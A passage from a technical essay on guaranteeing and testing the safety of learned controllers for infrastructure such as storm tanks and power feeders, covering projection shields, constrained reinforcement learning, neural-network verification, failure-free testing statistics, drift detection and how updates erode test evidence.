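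MPC solves an optimisation at every step, which can take too long on a fast plant. Engineers can instead solve it in advance for many states and train a network to reproduce the answers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle controller of this kind with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. On power grids, a network can be trained on solutions to AC optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's physical limits.

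The copy does not inherit the teacher's guarantee, because it is not exact. How much this matters can be worked out for the small tank used to compare guardrails, with its 5.0 m limit and worst inflow of 0.4 m per step. Let the teacher pump 0.4 − margin/4, and let the network's command never fall more than e below the teacher's. Then:

next margin ≥ ¾ × present margin − e

A margin that starts at zero or more can therefore never fall below −4e. If e is 0.05 m, the level may pass the limit by up to 0.2 m. An engineer can allow for this by training the network on a teacher whose limit is 4.8 m. The copying error has the same effect as extra inflow.

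The bound must hold in every state, but tests cover only some. Suppose engineers compare the network with its teacher at every 0.1 m of level and never find an error above 0.01. The teacher's command changes by 0.25 per metre of level, and suppose the network's changes by at most 2 per metre. Halfway between two test points, the error could then reach 0.01 + 0.05 × 2.25, or about 0.12, which allows an overshoot of nearly half a metre. Testing at every centimetre cuts the possible overshoot to less than 0.1 m and needs 501 points for a 5 m tank. A plant with six such measurements would need about 16 quadrillion points at the same spacing.

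Another approach checks the network's outputs against the plant's limits instead of comparing them with the teacher's. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes nine networks that predict optimal power flow from the loads on a grid. The task is to prove that no constraint violation exceeds a tolerance as the loads vary around a known case. The constraints cover power balance at each node, line capacity, generator limits and voltage. The task's proposers concede that their variations in load do not exactly match physical laws.

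### When a projection layer becomes a shield

Engineers can also build a limit into the network's last layer, using a projection layer that replaces the raw output with the nearest action in an allowed set. If the pump can deliver at most 0.5 and the network outputs 0.7, the layer returns 0.5. This guarantees only that the pump can carry out the command. To protect the water level, the allowed set must depend on the state and on a model of the plant. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Dalal and colleagues with a safety layer that projects a robot's actions so that limits such as maximum torque hold at every step.

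Projection takes little computation when each limit applies to a single output. A neural network for optimal power flow can clip each generator's output to its limits separately. But power balance links all the generators and lines through nonlinear equations, so finding the nearest allowed point means solving another optimisation problem, which the neural network was meant to avoid.

For the tank, the layer would return the larger of the network's command and 0.4 − margin/4, as the barrier filter did, so the formula can't be used to tell whether the layer is built in or a shield. A more useful test is to replace the network. If the layer is removed along with the old network's file, it was built in, and the engineer must check that the new file contains it too. If the layer stays and the new network's commands have to pass through it, it is a shield, and its proof still holds. Whether the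 layer was active during training doesn't distinguish the two, since a learner can train with a shield as well.

A method for water tanks in buildings falls close to this boundary. In *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) combine a learned pump policy with a trusted conventional controller. Their algorithm computes a set of safe actions at each step and restricts the learned policy to that set. They prove that blending the two controllers' commands in fixed proportions cannot give their guarantee for every possible learned policy unless the blend ignores that policy completely. They present the method as one controller, but it passes the replacement test as a shield because the guarantee holds for any learned policy.

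Their guarantee is also relative. It adds up a risk score, based on how far the level strays from its target and how hard the pumps work, and requires at every step:

risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × risk the trusted controller would have run up so far

Suppose λ is 0.5 and, by evening, the trusted controller would have reached a score of 80 while the learned one has reached 40. The inequality permits the learned controller a score of up to 120, so a single deviation could add 80 without violating it. Good performance in the morning can therefore offset a large deviation in the evening, and the condition sets no fixed limit on the water level.

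### Reinforcement learning with a limit on the average

The standard way to put a safety limit into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost c to the usual reward r, for example 1 in every hour with an overload and 0 otherwise, and a threshold d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c] ≤ d

E denotes the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit allows a feeder, a power line that supplies a district, to be overloaded in an average of one hour in 1,000. Storms fill 1% of hours, and the policy overloads the line in 10% of storm hours and never otherwise. The overload rate is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or about 9 hours a year, which exactly meets the limit. If storms later fill 3% of hours, the same policy with the same weights overloads the line in 0.3% of hours, or about 26 a year, which is three times the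 limit.

Kushwaha and colleagues rewrite the expected cost as a sum over states and actions, Σ x(s, a) c(s, a), where x(s, a) is the share of time that the plant spends in state s with the controller taking action a. That share depends on the weather as well as the policy, so a proof that the sum stays below d applies to the policy in a particular climate.

For a small problem with known probabilities, this form has a practical benefit, because the sum is linear in x and a linear programme can find the best policy exactly. Larger problems usually call for the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price λ on each violation:

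L = E[Σ γᵗ r] + λ (d − E[Σ γᵗ c])

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price, which rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack:

λ ← λ + α (measured cost − d)

Suppose that all storm hours look alike to the feeder's controller, and that in each one it can either cut off some customers, at a cost of 5,000, or overload the line. If λ is below 5,000, overloading costs less, so the best policy does it in every storm hour. Storm hours are 1% of all hours, so λ rises by 0.009α. If λ is above 5,000, the best policy never overloads the line, and λ falls by 0.001α. Each rise takes nine falls to undo, so over a long training run one policy in ten overloads the line in every storm hour and the other nine never do. Their average overload rate meets the limit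 exactly, but the operator installs only one of them.

The policy that meets the limit by itself chooses at random, overloading the line in one storm hour in ten. Kushwaha and colleagues report that, under Eitan Altman's 1999 theory of CMDPs, an optimal policy may have to randomise in other problems too. The operator would have to explain why one of two identical storms led to an overload and the other didn't.

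A limit at every step requires c ≤ d at each time t, not just on average. A feeder policy that meets it never overloads the line in any storm of the kind considered, even if the number of storms triples, though stronger storms might still cause an overload. Kushwaha and colleagues call such limits challenging for learning and note that designers often enforce them with external filters.

Bloor and colleagues also mention that training can include the limit by making any violation lead to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. But if the penalty is finite, the best policy may still risk it to avoid a smaller, certain one. If failure carries a total penalty of 1,000,000 and cutting off customers carries one of 5,000, the best policy keeps customers connected in any storm hour when the chance of an overload is below 0.5%. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently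 address closed-loop stability either, which means that the plant settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more widely. An engineer who wants to guarantee that the controller respects the limit or keeps the plant stable has to prove it about the finished policy.

### Checking a finished network

Formal verification takes a trained network and tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in a given set. A network with two neurons is enough to show how. Each is a ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Let z be the tank's level in metres above 4.0, and let the network compute:

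pumping = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.5)

The question is whether the tank's level can ever exceed 5.0 m if it starts anywhere between 4.0 and 5.0 m and each step adds between 0 and 0.4 m of inflow. The set of levels the tank can reach is called the reachable set.

A quick method propagates ranges of values through the network. With z between 0 and 1, the first neuron gives 0 to 1 and the second 0 to 0.5, so pumping lies between −0.5 and 1. Adding the worst inflow gives a next level of up to 5.9 m. The resulting range is an over-approximation, which contains every level that the tank can reach plus many that it can't, because the method treats the two neurons as independent although both depend on the same level. An over-approximated set that stays within the limit proves the controller safe, but this one exceeds the limit, so it doesn't show whether the controller is safe.

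The proof splits into two cases. When z is at most 0.5, the second neuron is off and pumping equals z, so the next z equals the inflow, which is at most 0.4. When z is above 0.5, both neurons are on and pumping is 0.5, so z falls by at least 0.1 and ends at 0.9 or less. z never becomes negative in either case. The level therefore stays between 4.0 and 5.0 m for ever, without a filter.

Two neurons have at most four on-off combinations, but 300 can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their work on the solver Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. One benchmark in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, so a verifier that could settle every network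 quickly could also solve a famously hard problem in logic.

Verification usually takes less time than the worst case, however. The best tools compute bounds, split only where the bounds are too loose, and discard whole groups of combinations at once. Checking a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons, originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition set a time limit of 116 seconds.

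*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The next year's competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended benchmarks. The sizes below come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Network in the 2026 competition | What the tools must prove | Parameters | Inputs |
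|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 138 million | About 150,000 |
| Optimal power flow | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The turn advice has stated properties | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | The limits hold and the safe set is invariant | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
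| Drone controller | The drone returns to a stable state | 275 | 6 |

The first row can be misleading because the tool checks the classifier against tiny changes to one image at a time, sometimes to a single pixel. A tank or a feeder needs a safety certificate that holds over the whole range of states, and the network that the tool checks for this includes the plant's dynamics as well as the controller. The networks in these proofs are tens of thousands of times smaller than the classifier.

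The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, but 1,182 of those verdicts were counterexamples, which show that the property does not hold. It also gave one wrong or unsupported answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Many verification algorithms model networks as computing with exact numbers, but real networks use rounded ones, and the rounding can change the verdict near a boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every claim that a property holds, so that an auditor would not have to trust the tool.

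In a separate competition, tools verify the controller and the plant together over time. The 2026 edition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, the car ahead brakes and the tools must show that a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps the rear car at a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions. The rear car's starting speed ranges only from 30 to 30.2. The range is narrow and the horizon short because the tools over-approximate the set of reachable states, and any unreachable states included at one step become starting states for the next.

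These proofs also assume a plant model. In the last row of the table, the drone's dynamics are a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof covers the controller combined with that approximation. The proofs also depend on assumptions about timing. Sasaki and colleagues note that one tool, immrax, assumes the controller acts continuously, whereas the benchmark controllers act at intervals and hold their command in between. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes differing results on two of 12 benchmarks to immrax's different abstraction of the problem.

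After every update to the weights, the operator would have to run the verifier again. (Some engineers replace the network with a decision tree, which is easier to check but is a different controller.)

### Why several verified policies can fail together

Suppose two batteries on one feeder each correct its voltage. When the voltage is off by v, each battery changes its output enough to shift the voltage by 1.2v in the opposite direction. Either battery alone turns an error of v into −0.2v, so errors shrink quickly, and a verifier would rightly certify that battery's policy as stable. Together they turn v into v − 2.4v = −1.4v, so an error of 2% becomes −2.8%, then 3.9%, then −5.5%, and keeps growing.

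Each proof is correct for a feeder on which the other battery does nothing. However, the sum of the corrections must stay below 2 (the invented batteries add up to 2.4), and that sum can't be determined from any one policy. With 20 identical batteries, each would have to correct by less than 0.1v. Adding a twenty-first could break the condition even if its supplier had verified it perfectly.

Du and Chan write the general case as equations in which each subsystem's rate of change includes a term for every neighbour. A proof about one policy can treat those terms as a bounded disturbance, but the bound depends on the neighbours' policies. Because the batteries react to each other, the disturbance exceeds that bound.

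The direct remedy is to verify all the policies as one system, but the joint state space grows exponentially with the number of policies, as it does for a centralised shield. The number of on-off combinations of the neurons also grows exponentially. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's standard language could not express properties involving several networks before version 2.0, which came out in 2026. The assume-guarantee method used for shields can avoid the joint state space if each policy can be shown to meet the guarantees that the others rely on.

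Training the agents together does not solve this problem. A CMDP can place a shared limit on the whole team, but that limit is again on an average and applies only to the team that trained together. If one supplier retrains its battery controller, the other agents face a plant they were not trained on. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe multi-agent reinforcement learning as a young field with many open problems, including limits that couple the agents.

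### What can be proved about a language model

Developers and operators build safety into a language model through training, a system prompt (its standing instructions) and an output schema, which prescribes the form of its answers. The schema comes closest to a proof. If only the prompt asks for a setpoint between 5 and 7 m, the model may return something else. A schema that sets this range guarantees it, provided the software that generates the answer blocks every continuation that would break the schema.

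Restricting a language model to a valid range of setpoints is like clipping a pump command, and has the same weakness: a permitted value can still be a bad choice, such as a setpoint of 7 m just before a cloudburst. An engineer might be able to prove that the level controller that follows these setpoints keeps the tank safe for any sequence within the range. But that proof would cover only the range and the level controller, since it would hold equally well if the setpoints were random.

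Training and prompts make bad proposals rarer but don't rule any out, whereas an invariance proof has to cover every input in a defined set. That set was the levels between 4.0 and 5.0 m for the two-neuron network, but for a language model it would have to include every possible combination of readings, warnings and operators' messages.

Du and Chan's proposed template requires less of the model, only a limit on how often it makes large errors. Even a low error rate might mislead if errors come in groups. Suppose one setpoint in 1,000 is badly wrong and the operator calls the model every ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six setpoints in a given hour are wrong is 10⁻¹⁸. If they share a cause, such as a misread weather warning that stays in the prompt for the hour, the chance is closer to one in 1,000.

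Some recent work extends these proofs towards language models. Ladner and colleagues include a text benchmark in which a language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into numbers, and tools must prove that a small classifier assigns the same class to every point in a box around them. The benchmark's two classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these handle images, not text. One benchmark uses image classifiers deliberately shrunk to at most 76,000 parameters. Another uses image generators, some of them built with transformers, that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) works towards verifying large GPT models. Tight bounds on a large model's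 answers would be a considerable advance, though someone would still have to work out how those answers affect the plant.

The strongest guarantees in Du and Chan's survey come from taking the language model out of the control loop. In systems such as LLM4PLC, the model writes code for an industrial controller in advance, and conventional tools verify the code before it runs. The proof is then about an ordinary program, which an auditor can also read. For models that act while the plant is running, Du and Chan identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. If a language model also translates the engineers' requirements into the formal specification for verified code, a mistranslated requirement would pass every check, because the tools would prove that the code meets the wrong specification.

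## How much failure-free testing shows, and what change does to it

Testing a controller on the real plant needs neither a plant model nor a formal specification. Engineers run the controller and count its failures. A good controller usually has none during the test, so the test's value depends on how strong a claim a failure-free record can support.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. It gets through one hour with probability 1 − r, and through n hours with probability:

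P(no failure in n hours) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs a test so long that a controller failing at rate r would survive it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

n ≈ 3 / r

To claim with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours, an engineer needs 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or about 34 years. For 99% confidence, the test takes 460,000 hours, or about 52 years.

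Even a controller ten times better than the claim, failing on average once in a million hours, has a 26% chance of failing during the 300,000-hour test. One failure raises the total test time needed to about 474,000 hours, assuming nobody changes the controller in response.

An analyst with no prior opinion about the failure rate can reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. After t failure-free hours, the chance of another s hours without failure is t / (t + s). After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is 1 in 2, but the chance of ten more is only 1 in 11.

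Ten identical tanks could collect the 300,000 hours in 3.4 years if they fail independently. But ten tanks in one city go through the same storms, and their hours during those storms may provide little more evidence than one tank's.

### Safety integrity levels

The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that seldom have to act, Pepperl+Fuchs, an instrument maker, lists limits from one dangerous failure per 10 demands at SIL 1 to one per 10,000 at SIL 4. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out how much clean experience each limit requires. At 95% confidence:

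| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour of continuous use | Clean hours needed | Years on one plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

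The levels apply to safety functions, such as the storm tank's float switch. An ordinary controller need not have a level, but they still give a useful scale. A technician can test a float switch 300 times in a few days by lifting it by hand. A learned controller acts continuously, so the hourly columns apply to it, and it has no equivalent test.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, is the best-known pessimistic paper on what testing can show. It considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just met this requirement would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. For one program in the paper, the fitted trend reaches the target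 after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

Their formulas give much shorter test times for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. They set these systems aside as not truly real-time, but many supervisory controllers in infrastructure are of this kind. A storm tank controller that makes a decision every ten minutes makes 1.8 million decisions in 300,000 hours. A simulator that takes a tenth of a second per decision would get through them in 50 hours.

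Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test harness, here mainly the simulator, and the oracle, the procedure that judges whether each result was right. An oracle for the tank's level only has to compare it with 10 m. Judging a language model's setpoints is harder, because a bad setpoint on a dry day causes no flood and may pass as a success.

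Littlewood and Strigini also say their earlier work is often misread as claiming that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below some fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Meanwhile, the required failure probability has fallen from 1 in 10 million per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to 1 in a billion for a later British reactor design.

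IEC 61508 recommends development methods, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, but does not require developers to show that their software achieves the failure rate for its level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 while acknowledging that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Good methods make good software more likely, but Littlewood and Strigini find it astonishing that users of the standard still disagree about what a developer who follows them is entitled to claim. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

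### What a guardrail adds

A guardrail reduces the amount of testing needed, at least on paper. Suppose a learned controller makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 hours and its guardrail misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, the plant suffers:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 failure in 1,000,000 hours

Showing this directly would take 3 million clean hours. Testing the parts separately is far quicker. The controller needs 30,000 hours without an unsafe proposal, or 3.4 years, and the guardrail has to stop 300 unsafe commands that engineers inject on purpose. (With 95% confidence in each part, the confidence that both claims hold is at least 90%.)

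Now suppose that the controller and the guardrail read the same level gauge. In 10% of the cases in which the controller makes an unsafe proposal, it does so because the gauge has stuck, and the stuck gauge disables the guardrail too. The share of unsafe proposals that get through becomes:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

The plant now fails once in about 92,000 hours, nearly eleven times as often as before. Improving the guardrail's logic would hardly help, since even with perfect logic the plant would fail once in 100,000 hours. Adding a second gauge would reduce failures much more.

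The engineers could not have found the problem with their 300 injected commands, because the gauge was working during those tests. To learn how the guardrail performs when the controller goes wrong, they would have to observe 300 of the controller's own unsafe proposals. These come once in 10,000 hours, so the test would take 3 million hours, as long as testing the combination directly.

Butler and Finelli make the same argument about programs that separate teams write to one specification. Suppose two such programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers might take this as evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran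 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same inputs can be hard for both a learned controller and its guardrail, even if the two use separate gauges. For example, a cloudburst heavier than any in the training data may also exceed the disturbance bound that the guardrail's invariance proof assumes.

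A more defensible way to multiply uses q, the probability that the guardrail's design contains any fault at all, rather than the share of commands that the guardrail misses. Whether the design contains a fault does not depend on the weather or other operating conditions. The probability of a design failure of the combined system is then at most the controller's failure probability times q, as long as doubts about one figure are unrelated to doubts about the other. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies bounds of this kind for systems in which one channel is "quasi-perfect". A short, proven filter can plausibly have a small q. The stuck gauge is not a design fault, so the calculation must account for it separately.

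### What "the same conditions" requires

The argument so far assumes that future use will resemble the test. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs to be identical, not just similar. Some software, for example, switches to a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Past users' records normally don't contain that combination, so the software can have a failure-free history and then fail repeatedly at a new plant that produces it. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but when they turned on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

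They also require that the operators detect every failure, that the failure probability stay constant, and that the program's output depend only on its current input, or that its memory be reset often enough to have the same effect. If a program accumulates memory between restarts, everything it receives from one restart to the next counts as a single input. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore reject a hypothetical client's claim of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, because an exact sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown is unlikely ever to recur.

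For a frozen network without memory, each decision can count as a new trial, although decisions made during the same storm are not independent. A language model that starts every call from a fresh prompt is nearly memoryless in this sense, whereas one that carries its message history for a month completes one trial a month.

Ladkin and Littlewood call the standard's annex on such evidence sparse and sometimes misleading, and they wrote their paper to replace it. IEC, which publishes the standard, is revising the annex for a third edition.

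### Bounds on the effect of change

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard result about model mismatch, the simulation lemma. Run the same policy in a simulator and on the plant. Suppose that, from any state and after any action, the two never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of next states. If the reward function is the same in both and every reward lies between 0 and R, the expected discounted totals differ by at most:

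γ ε R / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R = 1, the gap can be 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, because a small error at each step affects every later state.

That is a bound on reward. A version for floods is simpler, over a storm of H steps:

P(flood on the plant) ≤ P(flood in the simulator) + Hε

To see why, we can imagine the simulator and the plant running side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. Until they separate, either both flood or neither does. The chance that they separate is at most ε at each step, and therefore at most Hε over H steps.

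A 12-hour storm has 72 ten-minute steps, so an ε of 0.001 allows a flood probability of up to 7.2% on the plant even if the simulator never floods. To claim less than one flood in 1,000 storms, the engineer needs an ε below about 1 in 72,000. If the simulator omits some event, such as a blocked pump, showing with 95% confidence that the event is rarer than this takes 216,000 steps on the real plant without it occurring. Those steps amount to 3,000 storms, the same number that a direct test of the claim would need.

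The lemma's bound can also be useless for continuous quantities. If a deterministic simulator is always wrong by a millimetre, it never predicts exactly the right level, so ε is 1 even though the error is harmless. Engineers can get a better bound by assuming that small differences in level have small effects, but they must justify that assumption.

The same comparison works between last year's plant and this year's. For controllers that keep learning as the plant changes, theorists usually bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy for each moment. Let B be the total change in the plant's probabilities and rewards over T steps. For plants with a finite number of states and actions, good algorithms achieve, apart from logarithmic factors:

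regret ≤ C × B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C depends on the size of the problem. The average loss per step is then C × (B/T)^(1/3). If the plant changes once and then settles, B stays fixed and the average loss shrinks towards zero, though slowly: eight times as many steps halve it. If the plant changes steadily, the loss never disappears. A change of 0.001 per step leaves an average loss of up to 0.1 × C.

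Neither result rules out a flood, because a learner can have low regret or a good average and still cause one. The learner also has to retry actions that used to be bad, in case the plant has changed, and one such trial on a nearly full tank could cause a flood.

### Drift detection and its delay

If old evidence loses value when the plant changes, the operator needs to know that it has changed. A common detector is the cumulative sum. Let x be the latest error of the inflow forecast, in units of its normal standard deviation, so that x averages zero while nothing has changed. At each step the detector computes:

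S ← max(0, S + x − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. In normal operation the 0.5 keeps pulling S back to zero. If a new car park raises the average error to 1, S grows by about 0.5 a step.

With ten-minute steps and normally distributed, independent errors, standard approximations give these average times:

| Threshold | Between false alarms | To detect a shift of 1 | To detect a shift of 0.5 |
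|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 days | 1 hour 45 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 | 133 days | 2 hours 45 minutes | 14 hours |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds only a modest delay, but even the shortest delay here is too long for the Gasan storm described at the start, which left under 40 minutes to act. The operator has to rely on the guardrail to get through that storm, though drift detection can help them decide whether to trust the controller in the next one.

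The delays also assume that every step carries information about the change, but the car park has no effect in dry weather. If each storm yields one useful measurement and there are ten storms a year, detecting a shift of 1 takes about a year.

Detecting a change by watching for failures is slower still. If the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 hours to one in 10,000, the first failure at the new rate takes more than a year on average. Operators can detect a change sooner by tracking more frequent events, such as guardrail interventions. A rise from one intervention in 100 hours to one in 10 would show up within days.

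### Which test hours survive an update

How much of a test record stays useful depends on changes to the controller as well as the plant, and learned controllers differ widely in how much they change.

| Design | What changes in service | What the test hours still support |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, however trained | The plant and its inputs | Claims about this network, while inputs keep their distribution |
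| RL policy that keeps learning | Also the policy, at every update | Claims about versions that no longer run |
| MARL team, all policies frozen | The plant and its inputs | Claims about this team, not about a member placed in another team |
| MARL team, policies still learning | Also every agent's surroundings, whenever another agent updates | Claims about past combinations of policies |
| Hosted language model | Also weights, serving setup, prompt or message history | Claims about one fixed combination of these |

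If a policy updates every week, each version runs for only 168 hours. A week without failures supports a claim of less than one failure in 56 hours, which is useless for a storm tank. Butler and Finelli remark that a failure probability that varies over time would require even more testing than a constant one, because engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

The problem is worse when several agents learn together. Suppose 20 battery controllers share a feeder, and each supplier retrains its own controller once a year, on a different date. Each controller looks stable, but the combination changes about every 18 days. A failure-free run of that length supports a claim of less than one failure in about 146 hours. During training, each agent's past experience also becomes misleading, because the other agents have since changed their behaviour. The regret bound weakens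 too, because the other agents' learning is part of the change B that each agent faces, and B may grow as fast as T if they never stop learning. Freezing all the policies at once solves this particular problem.

An operator using a hosted language model may not know that anything has changed. The supplier can keep the same weights but alter the numerical precision, the hardware, how it groups requests or the software that enforces the output format. Any of these can change some answers. The operator can fix the model version by contract and send the same 300 test prompts every day, with random sampling switched off. This test has a 95% chance of detecting a change that alters one answer in 100, but will almost certainly miss one that alters one in 100,000.

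An update need not wipe out the earlier record. As long as the old and new versions choose the same commands, the plant behaves identically under both, so:

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + rate at which the two disagree

Suppose engineers have logs of all 1.8 million decisions the old version made in 300,000 failure-free hours. They feed the logged inputs to the new version, and every command matches. The old version's failure rate is then below one in 100,000 hours, and the two versions disagree less than once in 600,000 decisions, or once in 100,000 hours, each at 95% confidence. Adding these bounds puts the new version's failure rate below two in 100,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence.

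Retraining usually shifts every output slightly, so exact agreement is rare. Engineers can allow a tolerance if they can show that the safety margin covers it, as with the network that imitated an optimiser. The earlier hours become irrelevant to the safety claim when the new version acts differently in the states where failure is possible and nothing else limits the consequences. Many updates are meant to change behaviour in those states. For example, engineers often retrain a storm controller to change how it behaves in storms. Even a bug fix can introduce a worse bug. A guardrail's proof still holds after these changes to the controller, but the 30,000 hours without an unsafe proposal came from the old version.

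The operator might argue instead that because 20 updates have gone well, the next one should too. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from no prior opinion, puts the chance of a good 21st update at 21/22, leaving nearly a 5% chance of a bad one. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) develops a more careful way to use experience of previous, similar systems.

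### Rare events and ranks

When each update restarts the count, simulation may be the only way to collect enough hours, but it can be too slow for very rare failures. If a controller floods the tank in one storm in a million, estimating that probability to within about 10% takes about 100 million simulated storms.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous storms more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose that only one storm in 10,000 is extreme, and that the controller floods the tank in 1% of those. Engineers simulate 10,000 extreme storms, see about 100 floods, and multiply 1% by 1/10,000 to get a flood probability of one in a million per storm. Seeing that many floods without importance sampling would take about 100 million simulated storms. But because the engineers simulated only extreme storms, if the controller also floods the tank in long, moderate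 rain with one pump out of service, the estimate omits those floods.

Splitting needs less advance knowledge of the cause. Engineers simulate ordinary storms until the water reaches 8 m in some of them, restart many copies from those saved states to see how many reach 9 m, and repeat for 10 m. If the probability of reaching each level from the previous stage is 1%, the product is again one in a million, and a few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate. Both methods estimate how often the simulated tank floods, so the results depend on the simulator and on the assumed frequency of extreme rain.

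Conformal methods bound future errors by ranking them against past ones. If 99 past forecast errors and one future error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the future error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest past error is therefore at most 5%. This bound holds for any distribution of errors, but not under drift, because errors from before and after a change are no longer exchangeable.

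### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply the rank argument to whole policies in order to decide whether a trained policy should go into service. They use two simulated plants, a proprietary model of a paper mill and a public benchmark of a chemical plant called Tennessee Eastman. The method has three stages:

1. Search for the boundary between conditions that the policy handles and conditions in which it fails, by varying sensor noise, delay, drift and other disturbances. A statistical model picks each new simulation near the suspected boundary, with preference for conditions likely in service. This took 152 simulations per policy, against 280 to 320 for two competing methods.
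2. Feed a summary of the search to a small neural network, the certifier, which predicts the risk that the policy is unsafe.
3. Add a safety margin to the prediction, based on the certifier's errors on about 500 other policies. If the total is at most 0.05, deploy the policy. If the prediction alone exceeds 0.05, reject it. Otherwise abstain and use a conventional controller.

Their definition of "safe" is fairly loose. Each run starts with a score of 1 and loses points for violations, severe outcomes and slow recovery, each weighted differently. The run fails if its score falls below 0.8. Violations during 10% of a run lower the score by only 0.05, so a run can include violations and still pass. A policy counts as safe if at most 5% of its runs fail, over a specified mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. At the paper mill a run lasts eight hours, so a policy can fail once every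 160 hours on average and still count as safe. These failures are not necessarily dangerous, but the rate is far higher than the dangerous failure rates in the SIL table.

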